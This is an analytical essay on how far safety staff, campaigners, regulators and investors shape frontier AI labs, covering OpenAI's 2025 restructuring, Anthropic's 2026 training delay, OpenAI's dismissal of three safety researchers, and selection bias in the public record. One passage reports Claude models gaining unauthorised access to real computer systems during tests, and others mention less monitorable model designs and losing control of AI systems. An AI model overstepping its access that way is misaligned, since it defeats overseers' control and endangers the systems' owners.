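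OpenAI began as a charity with the legal purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It later set up a business under the complete control of the charity's board. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The charity would have become a minority shareholder that funded work in fields such as health care, education and science.

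On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, had agreed not to oppose it.

*OpenAI*, a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, gives the fullest account of the terms. 80,000 Hours recorded it a week later with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the December plan. The table compares the arrangements as he describes them.

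| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Complete | Effectively none | Appoints the directors; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Mission takes priority over profit | On everything | On nothing | On safety and security only |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Broad, through the charity | Much weaker | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of changes that could weaken their oversight |

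The nonprofit also received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, compared with roughly 10 to 20 percent under the earlier proposal. It can gain more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI's charter stays in force, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI and start assisting it. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but so can two thirds of the other investors. Whitmer thinks the public's largest loss was the nonprofit's exclusive claim on AGI. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032.

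Whether this counts as a success depends on the baseline. Whitmer considers the deal better than the December plan, harder to call great compared with the old structure, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called the December plan something of an ambit claim, an opening bid that asks for more than the bidder expects to get. If OpenAI always expected to make concessions, comparing the final terms with that plan exaggerates what its opponents achieved.

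The attorneys general almost certainly changed the outcome. They had the authority to go to court to block the plan, a hoop test that few other parties would pass. In May OpenAI said it had made its decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. The final terms appear in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. These documents are close to a smoking gun, because a company has little reason to invent pressure from officials and would hardly volunteer a duty to give them 21 days' notice.

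It is less clear what made the attorneys general ask for so much. Whitmer's group and others had sent them arguments for months. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and legal scholars, published a letter urging them to stop the conversion. The letter came before OpenAI changed course, so the claim that it mattered passes the hoop test on timing. Whitmer says such advocacy gave the officials "wind at their back" against a rich opponent. He may be right, but he is judging his own campaign, and he deserves no more trust than a lab's safety researcher who takes credit for a safeguard. An effective altruist who had urged people to write to the attorneys general later admitted there was no evidence that any campaign had directly affected the terms.

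When OpenAI referred to civic leaders, it may have meant the panel of community advisers it had appointed that April rather than the campaigners. The attorneys general also had a duty to protect the charity's purpose and assets, so they would probably have demanded a fair price for the nonprofit even if nobody had written to them. The terms on AI safety are more unusual, and are where the campaigners most likely had influence. But OpenAI had already given the safety committee the power to delay releases in September 2024, so part of what the officials won was a binding version of an existing rule. A draft from the attorneys general's offices with a safety term added after a meeting with campaigners would be strong evidence of the campaigners' influence.

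On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees also asked the court to accept a brief in OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the conversion. The brief argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission. Unlike outsiders, the former employees could describe what OpenAI had told its staff about that control. But the court had not ruled on their argument when OpenAI changed course three weeks later. Some of them had also signed the coalition's letter, so we can't separate the brief's effect from the letter's.

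Musk's lawsuit and his bid for the nonprofit's assets may both have mattered. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the conversion before a trial but offered to hold one early, so OpenAI risked losing in court after it had restructured. In February Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets, which made it awkward for anyone to value them at much less. The bid might help to explain the nonprofit's larger stake, but it explains the safety committee's powers less well, since a bid affects only the price.

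Investors pushed in the opposite direction. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. This condition explains why OpenAI didn't keep its old structure. It probably also gave the attorneys general more leverage, because they could make OpenAI miss the deadline.

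Most plausibly, then, investors made OpenAI want a deal, the attorneys general had the power to refuse one, and campaigners and former staff made it easier for those officials to insist on safety terms. Very little of this was safety engagement in the sense of cooperating with a lab. Reformists can point out that the attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI's founders had made it a charity with a public purpose, though abolitionists can reply that the people who defended that purpose in 2025 did so from outside, several of them after quitting.

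The effect of the terms depends on whether anyone uses them. In November 2025 the safety committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. Whitmer worried that the volunteers would lack the nerve to block a product worth billions.

### Anthropic's training delay, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the key passage. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and mainly wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

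Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute had found another in its own testing. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also paused some training, although Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that it had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

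If we believe Amodei's denial, no single incident triggered the November delay. But the incidents may still have led Anthropic to raise the standard it then failed to meet. The company wanted the extra time for security and alignment, the same two areas it had blamed in August. This match is only weak evidence, because protecting weights from thieves is a different task from keeping a model inside a test environment, and a lab might want to improve both without any incident.

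Staff pressure is also well documented. In the August post, quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, and promised to explain how it would contribute. Coxon resigned nine days later, and three days after that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress on capabilities. Anthropic itself connected the letter to its policy on pace, which is better evidence than the order of events alone. But Amodei gave another reason in the essay, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

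On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies were arguing about whether to release new models, or even to train them. An Anthropic spokesperson said in the same article that the company had delayed pretraining to allow for more security. The delay came before the article was published, so the article can't have caused it, but the arguments among staff could have if they began before management decided.

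Insider influence is hard to identify at Anthropic because some of the insiders doing the persuading are also the managers who have to be persuaded. Senior leaders signed the staff letter, and Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, long before he founded the company. An email in which Amodei agreed with his safety team would show that they shared a view, but not that the team had changed his mind.

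Anthropic was under legal pressure too. The US government took its best models off the market for twenty days in June, according to an investor's newsletter, *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. By late November, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

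Yet neither the accord's reported terms nor any law required Anthropic to postpone a training run. A lab that was only preparing for regulation would be more likely to adopt something regulators had asked for, such as audits. In one case, Anthropic may even have influenced the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei recalls that he had already committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and that the accord then called for similar steps across the industry.

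There are also commercial explanations. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the shares began trading 11 days before the announcement and rose 15.9 percent on the day it was made. If Anthropic had delayed the run to attract buyers for its offering, it would have wanted them to know beforehand, but the announcement came too late for that. The rise in the share price may have had other causes, but it suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss. A purely commercial lab would also want better protection for its weights.

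Large training runs often slip because chips, data or code aren't ready, and this possibility needs its own hoop test. An internal schedule from October showing everything in place for a November start would show that the delay was real. If the schedule already had the run starting in January, Anthropic did the safety work in time it was going to lose anyway.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's leaders probably chose the delay for reasons they shared with much of their staff, after a summer in which their models had misbehaved and the government had shown it could intervene. Nobody outside the company can say whether they would have chosen it without the petition and the resignation.

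### How much the delay achieved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how long the six-week delay to the run postpones the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model gives a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, it takes roughly two or three weeks of delay to the run to postpone dangerous AI by one day. If staff pressure raised the probability of the delay by 30 percentage points, it accounts for an expected postponement of less than a day.

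Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since Anthropic can lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks while the arrival of the first dangerous system hardly changes. A step that sets a company back competitively is evidence that the company was sincere, but the step may not be useful.

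Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to find small steps inadequate. But it was more generous about another of Amodei's announcements, that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The group estimates with its model that keeping this up throughout the automation of AI development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

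The length of the delay is also an incomplete measure, because Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. If they stay there, their work could matter more than the six-week delay. To judge that, we would need to know what they produce and whether Anthropic hires others to replace them.

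### When the law changes and the staff stay

Legal pressure on a lab sometimes rises or falls for reasons that have little to do with its staff. A change of government, for example, can suddenly remove a rule while the lab's researchers stay the same. Labs that then drop the practice the rule required were probably following it because of the rule, while labs that keep it have some other reason.

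In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If companies had written safety frameworks mainly because they feared federal rules, they should then have become less willing to publish them. Instead, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025.

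This is modest evidence against the simplest version of the legal explanation. The order never required a safety framework, and the companies had promised in Seoul to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris that February. The EU was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI at the same time, so companies that sell in Europe still had a law to prepare for. Trump had also promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order, so executives could have adjusted their expectations months earlier. An investigator who compares December 2024 with February 2025 would miss any reaction that came in November.

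Legal pressure then rose again. The EU published its code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter requires a framework. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

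The effect of these rules should be easiest to see at companies with little safety engagement. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a finished one in August, a few weeks after the EU's code came out. It signed only the code's safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, though it already had a framework. The timing at xAI fits the legal explanation, but xAI had also made the Seoul promise, so this is another piece of weak evidence.

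A sharper test compares what the law requires with what it leaves optional. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it secures its weights. It doesn't require a promise to stop development. In February 2026, the month after this part of the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause but kept its framework. One reading is that the law now protects the required parts, while the optional parts depend on staff, management and competition, and can be dropped even at the lab with the most safety engagement.

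Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, so an ambitious optional promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. This may also have given Anthropic a reason to promise less, although competition could explain the change just as well. Drafts of the policy with comments from the company's lawyers would help to decide between the two explanations.

Even a clear result would not fully separate the influence of regulators from that of insiders. The frameworks that SB 53 requires closely resemble the earlier voluntary ones. If a company with no safety staff now publishes a framework, the law is the immediate cause, but people who had worked with the labs wrote much of the template. Reformists can claim some credit for that, but they can't claim that the company would have kept the practice without the law.

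### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied the same problem in industries with thousands of plants, where they can do more than trace a handful of decisions. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves to prevent a law. Campaigning for a law takes the public time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

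Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 units to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 4. If the companies offer voluntary measures worth 6, the public gains nothing more by campaigning. If the cost of the campaign falls to 2, the companies have to offer 8 to prevent one. Safety staff who give legislators a ready-made standard lower that cost, and can win more from the companies even if no law passes.

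The three economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, because they reasoned that citizens who are already organised can campaign more easily. Companies cut their releases more in states where the threat was greater, which supports the idea that companies respond to the threat of laws that have not yet been passed. But people in states with many conservationists may differ in other ways, for example as customers or employees, so this study is also open to confounding.

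In the simple version of the model, the public is no worse off with the voluntary measures, since 6 units at no cost give the same net benefit as 10 units at a cost of 4. Abolitionists who worry that safety frameworks forestall stronger laws can reply that this assumes the public can see what it is getting and that the companies won't withdraw the measures once the campaigning stops.

The chemical industry's safety programme is a cautionary example on both points. After a 1984 leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that its members had to adopt. For years the programme had no outside certification and no real penalties for members that ignored it.

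King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government. They compared how quickly members and non-members of Responsible Care improved, after allowing for the kind and size of plant. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' progress, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

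*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Dirtier firms were more likely to join and may have had harder problems to fix, so the study used statistical methods meant to correct for who chose to join. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

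These results don't transfer directly to frontier labs. Toxic releases are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and Responsible Care had aims besides cutting them, such as preventing accidents. The labs' frameworks also came partly from people who feared the technology, whereas a trade association designed Responsible Care after a disaster damaged the industry's reputation. But the studies show that an industry can adopt safety principles under public pressure without the firms that sign performing any better than those that don't.

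In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it. If frontier labs behave similarly, safety staff will achieve most at a lab that already wanted to be careful and is heavily inspected. They will achieve least at labs with poor safety records, which are the labs that worry people most.

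## Which episodes enter the record and which stay out

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American plants had to report their toxic releases to the government. No law requires a frontier lab to report what its safety staff asked for and how management answered. The public hears about an attempt to change a lab only if someone wanted to talk about it, was free to do so and found an audience. Because of this selection effect, the known attempts aren't a fair sample of all attempts.

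### Harms that didn't happen and arguments nobody heard

Successful safety work often leaves nothing to report. Suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in each of ten models from one lab and gets nine of the flaws fixed before release. The tenth causes an accident, and newspapers report one failure. To outsiders, the lab looks the same as one that had a single flaw all year and missed it.

Benton wants stricter rules for reporting near-misses as well as incidents, which would bring some of those nine cases into the record. He also argues that an AI company could now lose control of its systems without the public knowing. So some of the hidden cases are failures, and we can't assume that a fuller record would favour the safety staff.

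Arguments made inside a company can also stay out of the public record. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Christiano internally opposed OpenAI's push for larger language models, but Ngo can't find any public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. Someone using public documents to count attempts to restrain OpenAI would therefore miss one that failed, and might list Christiano, as Mallaby did, among the supporters of a policy he had argued against.

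Successful persuasion can be just as hard to see, because an employee who has changed a chief executive's mind may do best to let the executive take the credit, especially if the employee hopes to persuade them again.

Promises are most visible when a lab announces them and when journalists report that the lab has dropped them. Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally stood for about 29 months, and there was little to write about during that time.

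### Who talks

Employees can't freely describe unreleased models or private meetings, and outside testers often work under similar limits. METR, for example, gave Anthropic a veto over the publication of its review. Which episodes become public depends partly on who gains from describing them. Even honest accounts can differ, because people who have stayed at a lab for years have a reason to think the time was well spent, and may own shares in the company, while people who have just quit have a reason to think the lab was beyond repair.

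Zarkesh praised Anthropic's research, and Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. These statements are stronger evidence because each went against the speaker's interest.

Critics have held back too. Ngo found that he had once downvoted a post about the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. If others did the same, the shortage of early criticism is poor evidence that few people had doubts.

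### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's first explanation was that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

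A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story to the press about a less monitorable model design, and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had removed sensitive details from anything he shared and had kept his managers informed.

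Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished them for their views. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not publicly said what information they mishandled.

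Those who could supply the missing details have mostly not done so. OpenAI has the findings of its investigation, but publishing them might expose private messages or the information it was trying to protect. METR received Korbak's messages and declined to comment on the dismissals. The three former employees did not answer NPR's interview requests, and they may not know everything OpenAI found.

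Documents could settle one disagreement between the two sides. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. Comparing dated copies of the policies with Korbak's messages would show whether he broke a rule that existed when he wrote them. The IT department's records would show whether Wang had asked for her access to be removed. Without such records, neither abolitionists nor reformists can establish whether the dismissals were retaliation or an ordinary personnel matter.

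The dismissals also revealed an engagement attempt the public might never have heard of. Balesni had been working with several companies on commitments to keep their models monitorable, which includes being able to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He had discussed this with OpenAI's executives and board members, and understood that senior people supported it. Had he stayed, the public would probably have seen a joint announcement that didn't mention him if he succeeded, and nothing if he failed.

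In the letter, the writers count the Hugging Face investigation and the collaboration with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. A reformist could therefore count part of this episode as a success, although the headlines were about three people losing their jobs.

Korbak and colleagues also write that their former coworkers have become afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals will keep some future episodes out of the record, because frightened employees will tell outsiders less about their successes as well as their failures. But people who have just lost their jobs have a reason to see fear among those who remain, and outsiders can't easily check, since contented employees may be silent too.

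### Steps not taken

The record is thinnest for people who decided not to do something. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, raised this in a reply to *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to improve the performance of language models, such as letting them write out intermediate steps and building software around them to help with longer tasks. The group saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and worked on theory instead.

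Kulveit wrote that "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thought the group might have grown and become better known if it had pursued the ideas, whereas it actually struggled to keep staff and raise money until 2026.

Kulveit made a similar point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had praised for integrity. Kokotajlo became well known by joining OpenAI, leaving it and warning the public. If he had been more far-sighted, Kulveit argued, he would have turned the job down and hardly anyone would have noticed. Kulveit added that people pay attention to Ngo partly because Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo accepted that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and his advice.

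Uneven records affect Bengio's comparison between safety staff inside the labs and what the same people would do elsewhere. Insiders leave papers, policies and resignation letters, but nobody keeps a list of people who refused a job offer and what they did next. An investigator who looks only at former lab employees will miss many of the people whose careers would show how valuable it was to work elsewhere.

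Ngo replied that groups which give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. But another participant pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something, and thought it might be easier to take credit away from people who had done harm.

Someone else suggested that researchers publish a hash of each idea they hold back. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which doesn't reveal the text but can later prove that its author had written it. One person had considered this and decided it was too much work, because proving you had a *good* version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Another doubted that having the idea was a large part of the difficulty. Kulveit's own example is open to this doubt, since Google researchers had published a paper on scratchpads for language models in 2021. His group may have lost some recognition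 by staying silent, without delaying anyone by much.

Even researchers who look for a range of opinions can miss people. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and 2024. One question was what mistakes the safety community had made. Some named its support for the leading labs, and some its advocacy of an unhelpful pause. The interviewer chose people partly for diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to track down. Nobody the interviewer approached at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although many respondents criticised it. A count of the interviewed experts who regret helping the labs would therefore leave out the institute's staff, who might well have expressed the same regret.

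### Forty attempts

Suppose safety staff make 40 attempts to change a lab's behaviour, and 12 succeed. The true success rate is 30 percent, but the apparent rate depends on which attempts become public.

| Attempts counted | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Public, if a quarter of successes and half of failures come out | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Public, if three quarters of successes and a quarter of failures come out | 9 | 7 | 56% |

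The 18 percent figure could arise if managers take credit for good ideas while employees whose ideas are rejected resign and talk to journalists. The 56 percent figure could arise if the lab publicises its reforms and its refusals stay confidential. An abolitionist and a reformist who follow different sources could both count honestly and still get these two figures for the same lab.

The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two chances of becoming public. Let r be the chance that a success comes out divided by the chance that a failure does. Then

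visible odds of success = r × true odds of success.

The true odds here are 12 to 28. If r is 1/2, the visible odds are 3 to 14, and if r is 3, they are 9 to 7. If r is 1, the public sees the correct rate no matter how many episodes stay secret.

An investigator usually has to infer the true success rate from the public cases. Suppose they have found 3 successes and 14 failures, and believe only that r, the ratio between the chances of a success and a failure becoming public, is between 1/3 and 3. The true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 39 percent. Another hundred public cases wouldn't narrow that range, because they would have been selected in the same way. One lab's internal records for one year would help more, because they would show what share of its successes and what share of its failures had become public.

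### Choosing the cases first

The general remedy is to choose the cases before looking at their outcomes. Medical researchers do this when they register a trial before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to leave a failed trial unpublished. Someone studying frontier labs could list every model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released in a given year, then check whether outsiders tested each one before release. A list of every safety dispute reported in newspapers wouldn't work, because newspapers are more likely to report a dispute that ends badly.

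Some outcomes on a fixed list will remain unknown, but the investigator can count them. If the list has 40 attempts, of which 3 are known successes, 14 are known failures and 23 are unknown, the true success rate lies between 3 in 40 and 26 in 40, or 8 and 65 percent. This range is very wide, but it doesn't depend on a guess about r.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House provide a ready-made list. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. In 2025 researchers published a study of how far all sixteen had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 pass-or-fail indicators and accepted only publicly verifiable evidence. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and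 indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole group discussed the rest.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
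| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 23% |

The watermarking score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that make them averaged 84 percent. The score for securing weights is less certain, because the study's abstract gives 17 percent instead of 23. The whole difference seems to come from Palantir, a data company that isn't a frontier lab. The average is 23 percent if Palantir scores 100 and 17 percent if it scores zero. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

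Because the researchers chose the companies and promises in advance, a promise kept without news coverage could count as much as one that made news. But the company had to publish evidence that it kept the promise. A lab that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as a lab that leaves them exposed. The researchers accept that revealing too much about security could weaken it.

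The indicator closest to safety engagement measured whether companies had empowered their trust and safety teams, which mostly deal with the misuse of products. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, met it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have given their teams too little authority or resources, or may not have published enough about them. OpenAI came first overall in a study that used its flagship model from the end of 2024, the year several of its senior safety staff left. The scores alone would have given a very different impression of the company than that year's news.

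The study measures compliance but can't show what caused it. It doesn't compare the signatories with similar companies that made no promises, or establish what each company was already doing in July 2023. All sixteen met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but the researchers suspect this is because the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The study also doesn't measure how much contact each company had with the safety community.

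### Scorecards

Regular scorecards share some of these strengths and weaknesses. The best known from within the safety community are AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's index. They cover the same questions for every company, so practices that never make news can enter the record, and readers can compare editions to see when a company changes. Readers can also see that a company has published nothing on a subject, which is hard to notice from news reports.

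The scores are harder to interpret. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" on AI Lab Watch and saw it mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Habryka, who helped design the site, said the numbers help readers find where companies differ most. That is a sensible use, but it doesn't answer another commenter, who asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent meant.

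Scores can also rise when a company changes only what it publishes. Suppose a company meets 20 of 30 standards but has published evidence for only 15, so it scores 50 percent. It then publishes evidence for the other five and scores 67 percent. Staff who persuaded it to publish have made the company easier to hold to account, but they haven't yet made its models safer.

For the 2025 editions of its index, the Future of Life Institute sent companies a questionnaire in addition to using public documents. This can uncover unpublished practices, but each company decides whether to answer and what to include. The scorer's choice of questions also affects the results. Questions about safety frameworks will favour labs that listened to the people who invented them, while questions about whether a lab is racing to build superintelligence will favour almost no lab at the frontier. Publishing the questions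 and their weights before gathering the answers would at least prevent a scorer from adjusting them to help or hurt particular companies.

### A complete private record

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses one large investor's complete private record of its attempts to change companies. Nobody has such a record for AI labs. It covers 2,152 engagements, including the failures, with 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. Eighteen percent of the engagements succeeded, and successful engagements took about a year and a half on average.

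An investor with that record could have published its roughly 390 successes and kept quiet about more than 1,700 other attempts. The public would then have seen a long list of companies that had listened, but could not have calculated a success rate.

The study still has limits as a model. The investor chose which companies to approach and itself judged whether it had succeeded. Companies met 18 percent of its requests, but some may have been planning to do so anyway, so the share they met because of the investor is probably lower. There are also far fewer than 613 frontier labs, and an investor can threaten to sell its shares or vote against the directors, which a safety researcher usually can't.

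A similar log of safety engagement would need an entry for every serious request, written at the time of the request. An entry might look like this for the hypothetical lab that considered testing whether its models could help with pathogens.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Request and date | 1 March: let outside biologists test each new model for three weeks before release |
| Who asked whom | Two safety researchers asked the head of product |
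| Forecast without the request | 20% chance of any outside testing within 18 months |
| Other pressure | A hospital group has asked about testing; no law is pending |
| What the lab gets in return | The researchers will not publish the results |
| Outcome after 18 months | Outside biologists test each model for one week |

The forecast is the most valuable part because it records a baseline before anyone knows the outcome. Someone other than the person making the request should write it, since a researcher who hopes for credit has a reason to make the lab seem unwilling to change. The log should also include work that might speed the lab up.

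A lab could keep the most complete log, but it would also decide what to make public. Its employees could keep their own logs, but notes about private meetings might break the company's rules on sensitive information, a serious risk after the dismissals at OpenAI. Outside testers such as METR see several labs, though mostly through their own work and under agreements that limit what they can publish.

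Funders most resemble the investor in the study. A funder could require every grantee who works with a lab to record each request, including those that fail, and later let independent researchers examine all the records. But the funder would have an incentive to show that it had spent its money well, and it wouldn't see what the labs' own employees did. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute might be able to collect entries from labs, testers and funders if the law protected contributors.

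The entries could stay sealed for a few years. Hashes would work better here than for unpublished discoveries, because a request and a forecast fit in a paragraph. Whoever kept the log could publish the hashes immediately and later publish totals pooled across labs, so that readers couldn't easily identify a company from its results.

The letter from Korbak and colleagues contains requests that could go into such a log. They asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI has said it agrees with their recommendations. Altman had already publicly promised evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, so the letter should receive little credit if evaluators get it. Clear written rules for employees would be a better test of the letter's influence, provided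 someone records now whether OpenAI was already drafting them.

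## How far a mixed record should move each side

Suppose a funder keeps such a log for a few years, and it shows that frontier labs kept four of ten safety commitments and broke six. Reformists will talk about the four and abolitionists about the six, but we can't learn much from either number until we know how many commitments each side should have expected the labs to keep.

The usual tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. To use it, write your confidence as odds, so that 80 percent becomes 4 to 1, and multiply:

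new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Under Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours its rival, and a ratio of 1 shouldn't change anyone's mind.

### Ten commitments

Say a lab keeps a given commitment with probability 0.5 if safety engagement matters and 0.35 if it doesn't. Each kept commitment then has a ratio of 0.5/0.35, or about 1.43, and each broken one has a ratio of 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. For four kept and six broken, the ratio is

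(0.5/0.35)⁴ × (0.5/0.65)⁶ ≈ 0.86.

| Record | Likelihood ratio | Believer who started at 80% | Doubter who started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kept out of 10 | 0.86 | 78% | 18% |
| 6 kept out of 10 | 2.98 | 92% | 43% |
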